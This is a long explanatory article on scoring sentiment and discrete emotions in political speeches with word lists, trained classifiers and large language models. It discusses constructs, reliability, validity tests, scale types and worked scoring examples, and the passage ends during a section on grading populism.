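# Scoring the sentiment of political speeches with large language models: validity, precision and radar charts

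## What could a sentiment score for a political speech be measuring?

Sentiment analysis uses software to estimate how positive or negative language is. Political scientists apply it to parliamentary debates, campaign speeches and politicians' posts, and economists apply it to the words of central bankers. Older programs count words from lists of positive and negative terms. Many analysts now use a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to answer requests in plain language) instead. Given a transcript, the model returns a number for sentiment, and it can also score anger, fear, hope and other emotions.

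Analysts often draw such scores as a radar chart, in which several axes run out from one centre and a line joins the values into a polygon. They like it because one compact shape shows all the emotions together, and a reader can lay one speaker's shape over another's to compare them at a glance.

Before we can ask how well a score like "anger: 7" measures something, we need to know what it is supposed to measure, and the usual vocabulary leaves that surprisingly unclear.

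### Sentiment, arousal, discrete emotion and stance

Take a short invented passage, from a speech on the morning after a terrorist attack:

> "Last night murderers attacked our city. They left bodies in the street and children without parents. The ambulance crews walked into that horror and stayed until dawn, and this country owes them everything."

*Sentiment*, or valence, is how positive or negative an expression is, on one scale. Most of the emotional words in this passage are negative, so the whole passage would probably score well below the midpoint. *Arousal* is how intensely the speaker expresses an emotion, whether pleasant or unpleasant. It is hard to judge from the words alone, since a prime minister could shout these sentences or read them in a level voice. *The Automatic Analysis of Emotion in Political Speech Based on Transcripts* (Cochrane, Rheault and colleagues, 2021) treats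 sentiment and arousal as the two axes of a plane, following a model that the psychologist James Russell published in 1980. On that plane, anger is negative with high arousal, and contentment is positive with low arousal.

Fear belongs in much the same corner as anger, so two numbers cannot distinguish a furious speech from a frightened one. An analyst who wants to tell them apart needs separate scores for *discrete emotions*, which are named categories such as anger, fear, sadness, joy or hope. The passage could score on anger at the murderers, sadness for the dead and pride in the crews at once, and these scores would not cancel out as positive and negative words do on a single scale. Researchers have not agreed on a list of emotions. Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, note that some work with six basic emotions and others with 27.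 An emotion missing from the analyst's list gets no score, however strongly the speaker expresses it.

*Stance* is whether a speaker is for or against a particular target, whatever the tone of the words. In the passage, the speaker is against the attackers, strongly for the ambulance crews, and takes no stance on the police budget. Stance therefore has no value until somebody names the target, and an analyst who used the passage's sentiment score to judge the speaker's view of the ambulance crews would get the sign wrong. Stance can also differ from emotion. As Cochrane and colleagues point out, opposing a bill is different from being disgusted by it, and a vote records only the opposition.

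### What language models take "sentiment" to mean

If people use one word for several things, a model trained on their writing may do the same. Burnham (2024) gave an early description of this problem in *What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?* and tested it. Burnham observes that textbooks define sentiment as opinion and emotion together, which combines two things in one measure, like a badly written survey question. In finance, the word can mean the direction in which people expect the economy to move. One research team studied civility on social media with a sentiment model trained on product reviews rated from one to five stars.

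Burnham used two sets of tweets. One had 2,390 tweets about politicians, with human labels for stance (support, opposition or no opinion). The other had 2,000 tweets with human labels for emotional valence (positive, negative or neutral, in equal numbers). Burnham gave three models (GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and the much smaller Llama 3 8B) three prompts. One described stance and asked for it, one did the same for valence, and one asked for "sentiment" without defining it.

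On the tweets about politicians, the stance prompt reproduced the human stance labels best with all three models. The sentiment prompt came second and the valence prompt last. Burnham also compared the labels that each model gave the same tweets under different prompts. Sentiment labels matched valence labels far more often than they matched stance labels, and Burnham concluded that the models treat "sentiment" mainly as emotional valence. But on the tweets with human valence labels, the valence prompt did slightly better than the sentiment prompt with every model, which suggests that the models interpret "sentiment" as including something besides valence.

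Burnham estimates that a researcher who uses a sentiment prompt to measure opinions should expect the right label at most about two-thirds of the time. This figure comes from the overlap between a model's sentiment labels and its own stance labels. It reflects the difference between the two questions and doesn't account for ordinary mistakes in answering them.

The evidence is narrow because it comes from short tweets, a single wording of each prompt, and models that their makers have since replaced. Later work supports one half of the conclusion. In *Stay Tuned*, Griswold, Robbins and Pollard (2025) had two human coders score tweets by ordinary users for stance towards Joe Biden or Donald Trump, on a continuous scale from −1 to 1, and compared several prompts for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Omni. The sentiment prompt did relatively poorly against the human scores, especially on tweets that mentioned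 both men, partly because it did not name a target as the stance prompts did. A tweet praising Biden at Trump's expense needed a positive score for Biden and a negative one for Trump, but the sentiment prompt gave one score for both. When the prompt named the target, GPT-4 Omni's scores correlated with the human ones at about 0.78.

The claim that sentiment and stance are different measurements has held up. The claim that models treat "sentiment" as valence is less well tested, because Griswold and colleagues had no separate valence prompt. An analyst can avoid relying on that second claim by specifying what the model should rate. *VISTA* (2026), an audit of models that handle both images and text, used GPT-5.2 to rate responses from 1 to 5. The prompt instructed it to consider only the sentiment towards a named entity and ignore the overall tone, so the ratings measured stance, although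 the prompt called it sentiment. On a sample of 100 responses, GPT-5.2's ratings agreed with the human majority 91.5% of the time on whether a response was negative or positive.

### Four meanings of an emotion score

Even when anger is clearly defined, it may be unclear whose anger a score describes. Bagdon and colleagues distinguish four things that researchers study as emotion in text, and all four apply to a speech. The speaker may *feel* anger, and may *express* anger with or without feeling it. Listeners may *perceive* the speaker as angry, and may themselves *come to feel* an emotion, which could be anger, fear, boredom or delight at seeing an opponent lose his temper.

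Careful studies assess expressed and evoked emotion separately. *EmoBank* (2022), a collection of texts with emotion ratings, gave its raters one set of instructions for the emotion a writer expresses and another for the emotion a text evokes in an average reader, rather than in the rater. *E3mo-Bench* (2026) makes the same distinction for video. It acknowledges that a clip can contain both kinds of emotion but assigns each clip only one for a model to analyse, so its data cannot show how the two relate within a clip.

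A transcript is much better evidence for some of these four than for others. It is direct evidence of what the speaker expressed in words, but incomplete evidence of everything the speaker expressed. Cochrane and colleagues, for example, found that Canadian parliamentary transcripts conveyed sentiment but not arousal. A transcript is also decent evidence of what people perceive when they read the speech, though that is not quite the same as what people perceived in the hall. What listeners came to feel depends on who they were and what they already thought of the speaker, so a guess based on the words has to be checked against data from listeners.

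A transcript is poor evidence of what the speaker felt. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who marked the emotions they believed they had expressed in each. Other people and five language models then tried to identify the same emotions. Their agreement with the writers ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models did better than the human annotators on most emotions, and people of the writer's own age group, gender and race did better than people unlike the writer. If outsiders often miss emotions that writers believe they have expressed, their chances of identifying private feelings are worse.

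In a study by Bagdon and colleagues, people who wrote posts about an event reported both the emotion it had caused in them and the emotion they put into the post. The main emotion differed in about a tenth of posts, and readers were much worse at naming the expressed emotion in those posts. Readers also did badly when they misunderstood the event. Their F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses, was 0.61 in the quarter of cases where their account of the event was closest to the writer's and 0.34 in the quarter where it was furthest. A model given a transcript with no note of the occasion may misread a speech for the same reason.

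Posts about one's own life are also an easier case than political speeches. Politicians have more reason than most people to display emotions they don't feel, and a speechwriter may have chosen their words. A transcript's anger score is best read as a measure of the anger readers would perceive in the words. Claims about the speaker's state of mind need other evidence.

### Construct, reliability and validity

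In social science, a *construct* is a quality that a score is supposed to capture but that nobody can observe directly, such as expressed anger. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses the example of socioeconomic status, which researchers infer from things they can observe, such as income. Every such inference depends on assumptions. Inferring status from income alone, for instance, would give an artist with a fortune but almost no income far too low a score. With speeches, researchers observe words, and sometimes sound and pictures, and they make assumptions when they write the prompt, set the rating scale and choose the model.

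*Reliability* is how closely repeated or independent measurements of the same speech agree. Jacobs and Wallach describe a statistical model that rated an experienced New York teacher's effectiveness at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching does not change that much in a year, so the measurement was unreliable.

*Validity* is the degree to which a score measures the construct it is named after, and it depends on how the score is used. The sentiment score of the ambulance passage could be a valid measure of tone but a very poor measure of the speaker's opinion of ambulance crews.

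The two properties correspond to two kinds of error. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, follow an older tradition in political science in assigning random error to reliability and systematic error to validity. In symbols, one measurement *x* of a speech is

*x* = *s* + *b* + *e*

where *s* is the true value of the construct, *b* is a bias that is the same every time, and *e* is random noise that averages out to zero. Asking a model for the score a hundred times and taking the mean shrinks the noise. It does nothing to the bias, and the mean settles at *s* + *b*. A model that returns exactly the same number on every run has no noise at all and may still be measuring the wrong thing.

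To find the bias, researchers normally compare a speech's score with a *human benchmark*, the averaged ratings of human coders. Griswold and colleagues, for example, used two coders, whose agreement was high, at 0.85 on a coefficient with a maximum of 1. But agreement between raters is only a kind of reliability. In the study by Bagdon and colleagues, readers matched one another (an F1 of 0.57) better than they matched the writers of the texts (0.47), so the readers shared some of their misreadings.

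Chehbouni and colleagues add that human ratings often rest on vague instructions, so raters judge something other than what the researchers intended. They trace how three papers tested language models against one well-known set of human ratings of text summaries. Only one paper gave the model the definition of "fluency" that the human raters had used; another gave a different definition, and the third gave none. The same could easily happen with "sentiment". If researchers ask coders to rate the sentiment of the ambulance passage without defining the term, some will score its grim vocabulary and others its gratitude. The average of their scores would measure neither, but a model that reproduced it would be judged fully accurate.

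According to *The signal is the ceiling* (2026), a study of model ratings of survey answers, it is settled that language models can annotate text reliably, but it is still unclear what their annotations measure. The same seems roughly true for political speeches.

### Why a rating from 1 to 9 is at first only an ordering

Suppose a model rates anger in speeches from 1 to 9. If the rating is any good, a speech with an 8 is angrier than a speech with a 5. But the difference in anger between a 5 and an 8 may not be three times the difference between a 4 and a 5, because nobody has shown that the steps are equal. We also can't conclude that a speech with an 8 is twice as angry as one with a 4, because that would require a zero point that means "no anger".

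The psychologist S. S. Stevens gave this distinction its standard names in the 1940s. An *ordinal* scale gives only an order. An *interval* scale, such as temperature in Celsius, also has equal steps, and a *ratio* scale, such as length, has a true zero as well. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* quotes his warning that computing means is "of questionable propriety" when only the rank order is known.

If the steps of a scale are uneven, mean scores can rank speakers in the wrong order. Suppose speaker A gives two speeches that score 2 and 8 for anger, a mean of 5, and speaker B gives two that score 4 and 5, a mean of 4.5. A seems the angrier speaker. But if the real distance from 5 to 8 is the same as the distance from 4 to 5, the 8 would be a 6 on an evenly spaced scale. A's mean would then be 4, making B the angrier speaker, even though the order of the four speeches has not changed.

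Statisticians have long disputed how strictly to take this. Velleman and Wilkinson argue in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that people who apply Stevens's categories as rules ignore both early criticisms of them and decades of later work in data analysis. They have a point, since averages of ratings are often informative. A sensible compromise is to check whether a conclusion still holds when the spacing between scores changes but their order doesn't. If both of A's speeches had scored higher than both of B's, A would have the higher average under any spacing. With scores of 2 and 8 against 4 and 5, the ranking of the speakers depends on the assumed spacing, which the ratings alone cannot justify.

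## How does software turn a transcript into scores?

Software can look up a sentence's words in a list, run the sentence through a classifier trained on labelled examples, or put a question about it to a large language model. These methods can give very different results for the same words. Here is an invented sentence from an opposition speech in a budget debate:

> "This is not a good budget, and the minister has done a great job of closing our hospitals."

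Most people would read this as a complaint followed by sarcasm, but its two most emotional words are "good" and "great".

### Word lists

The simplest method gives each word a fixed value and adds up the values. VADER, a free program introduced for social media posts (Hutto and Gilbert, 2014), has a list of about 7,500 words, abbreviations and emoticons. Ten people rated each entry from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive) without seeing it in a sentence, and the list records their average. In vaderSentiment, the program's software package, "good" is worth 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5.

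Suppose that "good" and "great" are the only words in the invented sentence that have a value. Their values add up to 5.0. VADER converts a sum *x* to a score between −1 and +1 by dividing it by √(*x*² + 15). Based on word values alone, the sentence scores 5 / √40, or 0.79, which is strongly positive.

VADER also has grammar rules, including one for negation. When a word like "not" comes shortly before a listed word, the program multiplies the listed word's value by −0.74. "Good" now contributes −1.41, so the sum falls to 1.69 and the score to 0.40. The score is still positive because VADER has no rule for recognizing that "great job" is sarcastic here.

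LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a program that psychologists often use, reports the percentage of a text's words that belong to a category. If "good" and "great" are both in its positive category, the sentence scores 2 out of 18 words, or 11% positive. LIWC counts "not" in a separate category, which doesn't change how it counts "good".

How much this matters depends on the text. On the tweets that Hutto and Gilbert used, VADER reached an F1 score of 0.96, compared with 0.84 for individual human raters. But Ornstein, Blasingame and Truscott, in *How to train your stochastic parrot* (2025), tested several methods on 945 tweets about controversial US Supreme Court rulings, and the best word-list method they could build classified only 38.3% correctly. Just after the court ruled for a baker who had refused to make a wedding cake for a same-sex couple, one tweet read "Way to go SCOTUS!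 You really celebrated PRIDE Month." The word list classified it as positive, as might a human reader who didn't know about the ruling.

Length causes another problem, because VADER's formula pushes large sums towards the ends of the scale. A sum of 5 gives 0.79, but a sum of 50 gives 0.997. A long speech with slightly more positive words than negative ones can therefore score almost +1, so it makes little sense to run VADER on a whole speech. The advantage of word lists is that an analyst can trace every score to the words that produced it.

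### Classifiers trained on political sentences

A classifier learns from several thousand sentences that people have labeled. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output matches those labels as closely as possible. The model then estimates how probable each label is for a new sentence. If the training examples include enough sarcastic remarks about ministers, it may label the hospital sentence as anger despite the word "great".

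The political scientists Tobias Widmann and Maximilian Wich built such classifiers for German political texts, covering eight emotions: anger, fear, disgust, sadness, joy, enthusiasm, pride and hope. They also published their labelled sentences. *Political emotionalization in large text corpora* (Szabó, Ring and colleagues, 2026) used these as the core of the training data for MoresPulse, a classifier for Czech, English, French, German, Hungarian, Polish and Slovak. It labels each sentence as anger, fear, sadness, joy, disgust or "none of them".

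The team further trained XLM-RoBERTa, a language model already trained on text in many languages, on 45,271 labelled sentences, about 33,000 of them German. Coders labelled Hungarian and Polish sentences without seeing one another's decisions, and the team used machine translation for the other four languages. An early version trained only on the German data did badly, probably because some emotions were much rarer than others, so the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write more sentences for the rare categories. Even so, the final data had 9,300 examples of anger and only 1,949 of disgust.

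The team held back a fifth of the data for testing, and the average F1 score was between 0.81 and 0.82 in every language. These similar scores are less reassuring than they look, because the labels for four of the languages came through translation and no coder had labelled original sentences in them. An average over all categories can also hide a low score in one of them. As a further check, experts corrected mistakes in the model's output, and the team retrained it until it reached 75% accuracy for every emotion in every language. This is a sensible way to improve a classifier, but it is weaker evidence of accuracy than a single test on new sentences, because the team kept retraining until the model reached the target.

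A classifier can only assign the labels it was trained on. MoresPulse has no category for hope, and Szabó and colleagues note that a hopeful sentence may be labelled joy or "none of them". MoresPulse also gives each sentence only one label, so a sentence that expresses both anger and sadness counts towards only one of those emotions.

### Asking a language model for a number

With a large language model, the analyst can define a new construct in a few lines of text and needs no training data. The following invented prompt asks for a score for anger:

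> You will read one sentence from a speech in parliament. The speaker belongs to the opposition and is replying to a budget that closes eleven hospitals.
>
> Rate how much anger the speaker expresses in the sentence, as an average adult reader would judge it. Anger means hostility or indignation towards someone whom the speaker blames for a wrong. Do not rate how negative the sentence is, whether the speaker is right, or how the sentence makes you feel.
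>
> Answer only with a whole number from 1 (no anger) to 9 (extreme anger), or with NA if the text is not part of the speech, such as a note of applause.
>
> Sentence: "This is not a good budget, and the minister has done a great job of closing our hospitals."

This is *pointwise scoring*: the model gives one text a number on a fixed scale. Suppose it answers 7.

The prompt begins with background because a single sentence often doesn't contain enough facts to judge its tone. Ornstein and colleagues also began their prompt for the tweets with background, describing the court's ruling. They then added six correctly labeled examples, two each for positive, neutral and negative. With this prompt, GPT-3, an early language model, labeled 88.4% of the tweets correctly.

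The definition of anger separates it from neighbouring constructs. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, do the same for fear of immigration. They tell the model to rate only fear, anxiety or worry, and to ignore whether the writer dislikes, resents or blames immigrants. Some constructs may not need so much explanation. Le Mens and Gallego (2023), in *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, asked models to place sentences from British party manifestos on a left–right scale, and adding a long description of left and right made little difference. "Left" and "right" have fairly settled meanings in British politics, whereas Burnham's experiments showed that "sentiment" does not.

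The scale stops at 9 so that every score is a single token, one of the pieces in which language models produce text. Some models split a two-digit number into two tokens, which would make the probability of a score harder to read.

The last instruction lets a program collect thousands of answers automatically. Le Mens and Gallego asked for answers in JSON, a standard data format, without explanation. They also set the *temperature*, which controls how random the choice of each token is, to 0. The model then always picks the most probable token, so repeated runs give nearly the same answers.

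Analysts usually try several wordings of the prompt and can easily end up with one that suits only a few particular sentences. Ornstein and colleagues recommend designing the prompt on a small set of hand-labelled texts and then testing it on a second, larger set. Only a prompt that passes should be used on the unlabelled speeches.

### Using the probabilities behind the answer

Before a model answers 7, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Pointwise scoring keeps the most probable number and throws away the rest. A *probability-weighted score* uses them all:

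*s* = Σ *P*(*k*) · *k* / Σ *P*(*k*)

Here *k* runs over the points of the scale, from 1 to 9, and *P*(*k*) is the probability of each. The division is necessary because some of the probability belongs to other answers, such as NA. Suppose the model produces these probabilities for the hospital sentence and for a fiercer one later in the speech:

| Answer | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
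| Hospital sentence | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Fiercer sentence | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

For the hospital sentence, the numerator is 0.25 + 1.20 + 3.15 + 1.60 = 6.20, and dividing by 0.90 gives 6.89. The same calculation for the fiercer sentence gives 6.80 / 0.90 = 7.56. Pointwise scoring would have given both sentences a 7.

The method helps with *heaping*, the crowding of a model's scores on a few numbers, but only if the model spreads its probabilities, and many models don't. GPT-4 put more than 99% of the probability on a single label for over 70% of the tweets that Ornstein and colleagues gave it. An average weighted by such probabilities is practically the same as the plain answer. Asking the model to reason step by step before it answers can also concentrate the probabilities, so Licht and colleagues left such reasoning out of their tests.

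Another obstacle is that companies that sell access to closed models often reveal few or none of these probabilities. OpenAI's service returned the 20 most probable tokens for GPT-4o, and for more than 90% of texts those 20 did not include all nine digits. The missing digits are the improbable ones, so an analyst can often still calculate a good approximation. If a company reveals no probabilities, an analyst cannot use the formula.

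### Comparing two texts at a time

People often find it easier to say which of two speeches is angrier than to give each a number. In *pairwise comparison*, the model answers that kind of question for many pairs, and a statistical model turns the answers into scores. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each text *i* a score *z*ᵢ and assumes that the probability of *i* beating *j* is

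*P*(*i* beats *j*) = exp(*z*ᵢ) / (exp(*z*ᵢ) + exp(*z*ⱼ))

Suppose three speeches, A, B and C, have anger scores of 1.33, 0.33 and −1.67. Since exp(1.33) is about 3.78 and exp(0.33) is about 1.39, A should beat B with a probability of 3.78 / (3.78 + 1.39), or 73%. B should beat C 88% of the time, and A should beat C 95% of the time. In practice, the analyst starts with the results of the comparisons, and software finds the scores that make those results most probable.

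The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to all three would change nothing. Analysts therefore fix the level by convention, for example by making the scores sum to zero, as here. A's score of 1.33 means only that A is angrier than B and C, and all three speeches could still be mild. With the pointwise prompt, a low score is at least meant to indicate that a speech contains little anger.

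The model's choice can also depend on which text comes first in the prompt. To reduce this bias, Licht and colleagues presented each pair in four layouts, swapping the order of the texts, the labels "1" and "2", both or neither. For one pair, the probability that the model preferred a particular text was 0.996 in the original layout, 0.803 with the order swapped, 0.301 with the labels swapped and 0.651 with both swapped. The average, 0.688, still favours that text, but falls well short of the near certainty in the original layout.

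Comparing every pair of texts soon becomes impractical. One set of 935 campaign advertisements has 436,645 possible pairs. Researchers collected human judgements for about 9,500 of them, so each advertisement appeared in roughly 20 comparisons. That is enough if the comparisons connect all the texts, directly or through others. If no comparison links two groups of speeches, the software cannot determine the distance between their scores. A speech that wins every comparison is also a problem, because its best-fitting score is infinitely high unless the analyst adds a penalty for extreme values.

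Licht and colleagues found that when they prompted language models, pairwise comparison did no better overall than probability-weighted scoring. Pairwise comparison also costs more. It is mainly useful to analysts who cannot see the model's probabilities or who want to compare the results with pairwise human judgements.

### From sentences to a speech

A speech may have hundreds of sentences, and the analyst usually wants one number for each emotion. Le Mens and Gallego score every sentence separately and take the mean. They borrowed this procedure from earlier research with human coders and applied it to 18 British manifestos and 36 speeches in the European Parliament.

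They also tried giving the model a whole manifesto in one prompt. The overall match with expert ratings was about as good as before on economic policy but worse on social policy, and on both, the scores were less able to distinguish manifestos of the same party. GPT-4 Turbo returned no social policy score for two manifestos. But for US senators, a single prompt with 100 tweets worked about as well as 100 separate prompts. The researchers suspect that sentence-by-sentence scoring did well on the manifestos partly because the experts had also worked sentence by sentence. Their study measured ideology and policy positions, so it is uncertain whether the advantage carries over to emotions, which may depend more on what came earlier in the speech.

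A speech's mean score can hide most of what a listener would notice. If the first ten sentences of a speech attack the government and score −0.8 for sentiment, and the last ten promise a better future and score +0.8, the mean is 0. A speech that only lists committee dates also has a mean of 0. Separate scores for anger and hope would distinguish the two speeches, but the means would be the same whether a speech moved from anger to hope or from hope to anger. An analyst who cares about such shifts should keep the sentence scores in order and report their spread along with the mean.

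Sentences to which the construct doesn't apply are harder to handle. Le Mens and Gallego told their models to answer "NA" to texts without political content and left those texts out of the average. Of 899 tweets by members of Congress, GPT-4o scored 557, GPT-4 Turbo 469 and the small model Llama 3 8B 891. The omissions were mostly reasonable, since human raters also declined more often to rate the tweets that GPT-4o left out. But when two models omit different texts, their averages are based on different sets of texts.

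When scoring ideology, it makes sense to leave out texts that have no position between left and right. Giving a tweet about a football match a 50, for example, would pull its author's score towards the centre. But a calm sentence does have an anger score, the lowest one. Suppose four sentences of a ten-sentence speech score 7 for anger and the other six are purely factual. If the factual sentences count as 1, the mean is 3.4, which describes how angry the speech is as a whole. If the analyst drops them, the mean is 7, which describes only the angry sentences.

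This choice can reverse a trend. Szabó and colleagues ran MoresPulse on more than five million sentences from the Hungarian parliament. Their counts imply that angry sentences rose from 27.3% of all sentences in 1998–2002 to 31.0% in 2018–2022. As a share of *emotional* sentences, anger fell over the same period, from 69.5% to 67.7%, because other emotions grew faster.

### Training a cheaper classifier on a model's labels

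Prompting costs little for a small project. Le Mens and Gallego paid $1.50 to score 900 tweets with GPT-4, compared with £1,626 for human ratings. But the cost and waiting time add up with millions of sentences, so many researchers use a large model only to produce training data.

Algan, Davoine and colleagues, in *Emotions and Policy Views*, split tweets and speeches into sentences and had GPT-4o mini label 200,000 of them. Equal numbers came from official accounts, ordinary users, campaign speeches and speeches in Congress. They then converted sentences to *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and trained a classifier to predict GPT-4o mini's labels from them. The classifier could label the rest of the material, including about 1.8 million contributions to debates in Congress, without any more prompts. The researchers also checked a random sample by hand.

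That check is essential because the classifier learns to reproduce the large model's labels, including its systematic mistakes. If GPT-4o mini labelled sarcasm as joy, the classifier would learn to do the same, and a test against more GPT-4o mini labels would count these errors as correct. Flaws in the prompt can reach the classifier in the same way. The prompt printed in the slides of Algan and colleagues is worded as a request for the "main topic" of a sentence, but the permitted answers are emotions, and anger is listed twice. A capable model would probably interpret the request as intended, but if this wording was used in the real run, every label depends on that interpretation.

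Training data can also consist of pairs. Licht and colleagues trained small models to give each text a score *r*, using pairs in which people had chosen the text with more of some quality. For each pair, the training procedure tries to reduce

loss = −log *P*, where *P* = exp(*r*₁) / (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂))

and *r*₁ is the score of the text that people chose. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again. If the model scores the chosen text 2 and the other 1, the loss is 0.31. If it has them the wrong way round, the loss is 1.31, and training changes the model more. After training, the model can score a new speech on its own, with no further comparisons. As few as 1,000 pairs could be enough to match a much larger prompted model.

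A classifier on the researcher's own computer also stays the same. In January 2024, OpenAI withdrew the GPT-3 models that Ornstein and colleagues had used, before their article appeared in print, so nobody can rerun that part of the analysis exactly.

### The choices behind the final number

By the time a speech has a score for anger, the analyst has made at least six decisions, each of which can move it:

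| Choice | How it can change the score |
|---|---|
| Unit of text | In a mean over sentences, "Shame!" counts as much as a sentence of sixty words. |
| Scale | A 5 means moderate anger on a scale from "none" to "extreme", but neutral on a scale from "very negative" to "very positive". |
| Prompt | Without a note about the hospital closures, a model is more likely to take "great job" as praise. |
| Model | Licht and colleagues found at best moderate agreement between models given the same prompt and scale. |
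| Averaging | The ten-sentence speech scores 3.4 or 7, depending on what happens to its factual sentences. |
| Standardising | The score comes to depend on which other speeches are in the collection. |

Standardising means rescaling scores so that an analyst can compare them across emotions or methods. One common version sets the lowest score in a collection to 0 and the highest to 1. Suppose the mean anger scores in a collection run from 2 to 4. The speech with 3.4 then gets (3.4 − 2) / (4 − 2) = 0.7, which looks fairly angry. If the analyst adds a speech with a score of 9, the speech with 3.4 drops to (3.4 − 2) / (9 − 2) = 0.2, although its text has not changed.

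## Which tests would show that a score is valid?

With so many choices behind a speech's anger score, an analyst has to find out whether the result still measures anger. Political scientists often turn for guidance to *Measurement Validity*, an article that Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001. Adcock and Collier treat the various tests as different kinds of evidence for a single property, validity, so passing one test does not excuse a score from the others. For an anger score, the main tests look like this:

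| Test | What the analyst does | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Reads the speeches with the highest and lowest scores | The "angriest" speeches include messages of condolence. |
| Content validity | Compares the prompt, word list or training labels with the definition of anger | The prompt covers insults but leaves out cold indignation. |
| Agreement with a human benchmark | Compares the scores with coders' average ratings of new speeches | The scores hardly follow the ratings, or follow them only at the extremes. |
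| Convergence | Measures anger again by a method with different weaknesses | The two methods pick out different speeches as angry. |
| Discrimination | Compares anger scores with separate measurements of fear | The anger scores match fear ratings as well as they match anger ratings. |
| Prediction | Checks something that anger should cause or follow from | Speakers instructed to sound angry score no higher than before. |
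| Equal accuracy | Repeats the benchmark test for each party, gender, language and period | The errors run in one direction for one party and not for another. |

### Reading the speeches and checking the definition

Face validity is quick to test, but the test is easy to pass because a reader who knows that a speech scored high for pride will look for pride in it. *Politics of Feelings* (Aroyehun, 2026) scored 1.77 million speeches from the US Congress between 1973 and 2024 for eight emotions, using a classifier by Widmann and Wich. The highest scores looked plausible. In one passage with a high anger score, a speaker complained that the House had "created another monumental disaster". In speeches with high pride scores, speakers thanked staff, honoured constituents or celebrated local communities.

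The pride examples raise a question of content validity. Members of Congress routinely honor people from their districts, and a researcher has to decide whether these tributes count as pride. Aroyehun found that pride rose in both parties over the period. If tributes count, the rise could mean only that members now spend more of their speaking time on them.

A detailed definition makes content validity easier to check. In *Populism Meets AI*, Jung, Chatterley and colleagues (2025) asked models to grade populism, which treats politics as a moral struggle between a virtuous people and a corrupt elite. Their prompt explains six elements of populist speech, such as the idea of a conspiring elite, and six opposing elements. It also contains ten example speeches, with grades from 0 to 2 and the reasoning behind each grade. Seven of the examples came from the standard training material for human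 coders, which had nothing between 0.3 and 1.0, so the team added three more, two of them in that gap.

### How noisy human ratings limit the result

When coders disagree about a speech, their average contains some random error, and even a perfect anger score cannot match random error. The less reliable the human average is, the lower the correlation a perfect score could reach. Statisticians can correct for this with a formula that goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman in 1904:

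r_true = r_observed / √(reliability of the human average)

Here r_true estimates how well the model's scores would correlate with the average of an unlimited number of similar coders.

Suppose three coders rate the anger in 200 speeches, and the ratings of any two of them correlate at 0.50. Averaging the ratings makes them more reliable. If *r* is the correlation between two coders, the average of *k* coders has a reliability of *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), which here is 1.5 / 2, or 0.75. Because the average still contains some error, even a model that measured the coders' shared judgment perfectly would be expected to correlate with it at only √0.75, or about 0.87. A model's observed correlation of 0.65 therefore understates its agreement with that shared judgment, and dividing by √0.75 corrects it to about 0.75. With ten coders, the ceiling would rise from 0.87 to about 0.95.

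The correction removes only random error. If the coders and the model both score sarcasm as praise, this shared error raises the observed correlation, and the correction raises it further. A careful study therefore reports both the observed and corrected correlations, along with the reliability used in the correction.

Disagreement between people also limits how often a model can match their judgments when they choose between two texts. *JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) repeated seven published studies with three current models. JEV, a commercial model released in September 2026, returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. The other two were GPT-6 Luna, a cheap model from OpenAI, and Qwen3.8-27B, which anyone can download. In one study, people had judged which of two survey answers showed more knowledge of interest rates. Two judgments of the same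 pair agreed only 75.2% of the time. When judges disagree about a pair, any answer contradicts at least one of them, so no model could have matched more than 87.1% of the judgments, and JEV matched 80.1%.

JEV thus agreed with the judges more often than they agreed with one another, but this does not make it a better judge. If three people split two to one on every comparison, a model that always sides with the majority agrees with two-thirds of their judgments, while any two of the people agree with each other only one-third of the time on average.

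### Policy positions in manifestos and speeches

Denney and DiGiuseppe also returned to the 18 British manifestos and 36 European Parliament speeches that Le Mens and Gallego had used. Between four and six political scientists had coded each of the 18,263 manifesto sentences. The speeches came from a single debate in 2010 about state aid for closing uncompetitive coal mines. Crowd workers had coded them in six languages, and the benchmark was the average of the six results. Each document's score was again the mean of its sentence scores. The table gives the correlations with the human benchmarks:

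| Model | Manifestos, economic policy | Manifestos, social policy | Speeches, coal subsidies |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

These are strong results, but the manifestos come from only three parties, and a model that recognises a Labour manifesto could infer its position from the party rather than from the sentences. In another of the seven studies, the models were given only the names and countries of European parties and chose which of two was further right. The resulting scales correlated with expert placements at an average of 0.88 for JEV and 0.84 for GPT-6 Luna over eight election years. A stricter test would compare manifestos from the same party.

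The coal debate is a harder test for a model to pass using general knowledge, because it can't infer what members thought about closing mines from their party's name. The test also separates good models from bad ones. One older model in the original study had a correlation of −0.52, meaning it tended to place supporters of the subsidies on the opponents' side.

### When a test covers only the extremes

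Jung and colleagues had models grade the populism of 12 speeches, four each by David Cameron, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and the Montenegrin leader Milo Đukanović. Each model graded every speech five times. The grades from GPT-5, with its reasoning set to high, had a correlation of 0.97 with the human grades. For the weakest model, Llama 4 Scout, the correlation was 0.61.

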